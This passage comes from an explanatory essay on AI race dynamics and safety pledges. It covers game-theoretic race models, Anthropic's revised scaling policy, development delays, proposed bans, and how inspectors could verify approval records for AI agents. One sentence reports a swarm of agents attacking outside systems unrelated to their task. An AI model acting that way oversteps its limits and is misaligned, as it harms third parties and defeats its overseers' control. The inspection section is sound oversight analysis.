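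A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety, so a large μ corresponds to a low performance cost.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at

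s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team wins less often, and so expects to suffer less from its own carelessness.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
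| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can better judge when cutting safety would help them win. A team without this knowledge has to choose one safety level for every race it might be in, and in many of those races cutting safety wouldn't change who wins. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by cutting safety further. The risk of disaster is then 70%.

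There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to finish first among five than among two.

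The result about information concerns knowledge of capabilities. The model doesn't include inspections that confirm a rival is keeping to a safety standard, so the result can't be assumed to apply to them. A culture of secrecy could also make it harder for rivals to trust one another, as the forum article *AI race* warns.

### Does the first to finish win?

So far, coming first has not ended the race. Amodei says the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that is a few months behind can still sell its models and catch up later. In the race model, this is similar to lower enmity, because losing is less bad. With five teams that know nothing of each other, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

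The assumption could still become true if AI takes over most AI research, because a three-month lead might then grow instead of closing. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a collective slowdown.

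Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's safety and let teams choose only once. But any company's agents can cause harm, and small accidents can change how companies behave before a large one happens. In his September essay, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of the speed of recent progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems unrelated to their task.

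The model also treats safety only as a competitive disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence, and that better practices don't justify this if even the best current ones are inadequate. Recruitment probably helps spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up its main product.

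### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's safety policy was the best-known test of whether one developer would bear a large cost alone. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks. They also point out that, from the second version on, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

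Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the commitment to pause. It argues that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had attributed such racing to shortsighted greed in 2012.

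Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to follow stronger industry-wide standards where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A player in the repeated game would make the same kind of conditional promise, which depends on Anthropic being able to see what the other developers do.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could have forced a pause.

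Others were harsher. On November 18, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 signers by November 24, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, since it no longer promises to pause, but it published the change and its reasons, so "quietly" is unfair.

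None of these pledges required Anthropic to stop selling agents, so they are only indirect evidence about bounded systems. But a company that won't promise to pause on its own when its safeguards are inadequate is unlikely to give up agents while its competitors keep selling them.

### Six weeks for two or three days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related projects. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the competitors are (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused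 For Six Weeks*, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Both descriptions can be right, because a six-week delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead while giving the world less than half a week of extra time. On these figures, Anthropic waits 14 to 21 days for each day that everyone gains, so it has a strong reason to want rivals to wait too. But counting days leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If it makes the new model harder to steal and better aligned, the delay has achieved its stated purpose even if dangerous capabilities arrive on schedule.

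Anthropic also said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving AI capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effect of such waits if developers kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
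|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model, so their similar results are not independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their 126 days are about a third of a year, whereas Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

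Joint pledges have been easier to obtain than pledges that require sacrifices. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment. An outside auditor could still be useful later if governments add substantive rules for it to check.

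### Whom would a ban bind?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

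A ban would add the penalty missing from the two-developer game, at least for American companies. Whether it would protect bounded systems depends on how it defines the AI it prohibits. A ban based on intelligence alone could cover even a non-agentic design such as LawZero's Scientist AI, while a ban on AI that improves AI without human approval would allow that design.

An American law also can't stop a Chinese developer. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind and keep improving, a longer American pause would let them catch up. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show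 that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to align very capable AI. If it takes a year or two, the United States might manage with its existing lead, but if it takes a decade, its rivals would have to slow down too.

### Refrigerants and germ weapons

International restraint has worked for some technologies. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard coolants in refrigerators and propellants in spray cans, but they damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments limited CFCs and later phased them out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and production has fallen by about 99%.

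Governments used both of Christiano's approaches. Chemical companies developed substitutes that kept food just as cold, which reduced the performance lost by switching, and the trade rules penalized countries that held out. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

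Restraint on biological weapons failed in the Soviet Union. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969, and a treaty that banned them but did not provide for routine inspections opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Some people in the Soviet program assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

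Autonomous AI resembles both CFCs and germ weapons in some ways. As with CFCs, ordinary businesses want the product but would accept a substitute that worked as well. Bounded systems are already good substitutes for some jobs but not for others. As with germ weapons, a violation could take place inside an ordinary-looking building and leave no trace in the air.

### What would inspectors check?

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center and measure its electricity use, which helps them enforce a limit on computing. A limit on autonomy is harder to check, because the same model on the same chips can draft a plan for approval or carry it out. Inspectors would need to know what the system has permission to do, what it has done and who approved each step.

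Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators of this kind. They could check whether a random sample of an agent's actions had the required approval. If 1% of actions lacked it, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But this works only if the record of actions is complete, so the evaluators would also have to compare it with the computing the company used.

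Inspectors would then have to find out whether the approvers were really reviewing the actions. They could check the pace, since someone who approves 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day has under three seconds for each. They could also insert dangerous requests and count how many the approvers refuse, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In the two-developer game, switching to agents gains a developer $10 million a year. If inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a violation, a fine of more than $50 million makes the expected penalty larger than the gain.

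Such inspections are practical for a few large developers and the companies that host their models, but not for everyone who can download a model and run it in a loop on their own computer. A verifiable limit would therefore probably have to begin with large-scale uses, such as automated AI research inside the leading companies. Rival governments would also worry that inspectors might leak secrets. They would have another reason for caution, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, detailed knowledge of a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Inspectors could reduce both problems by reporting only whether a laboratory had kept to the limit.
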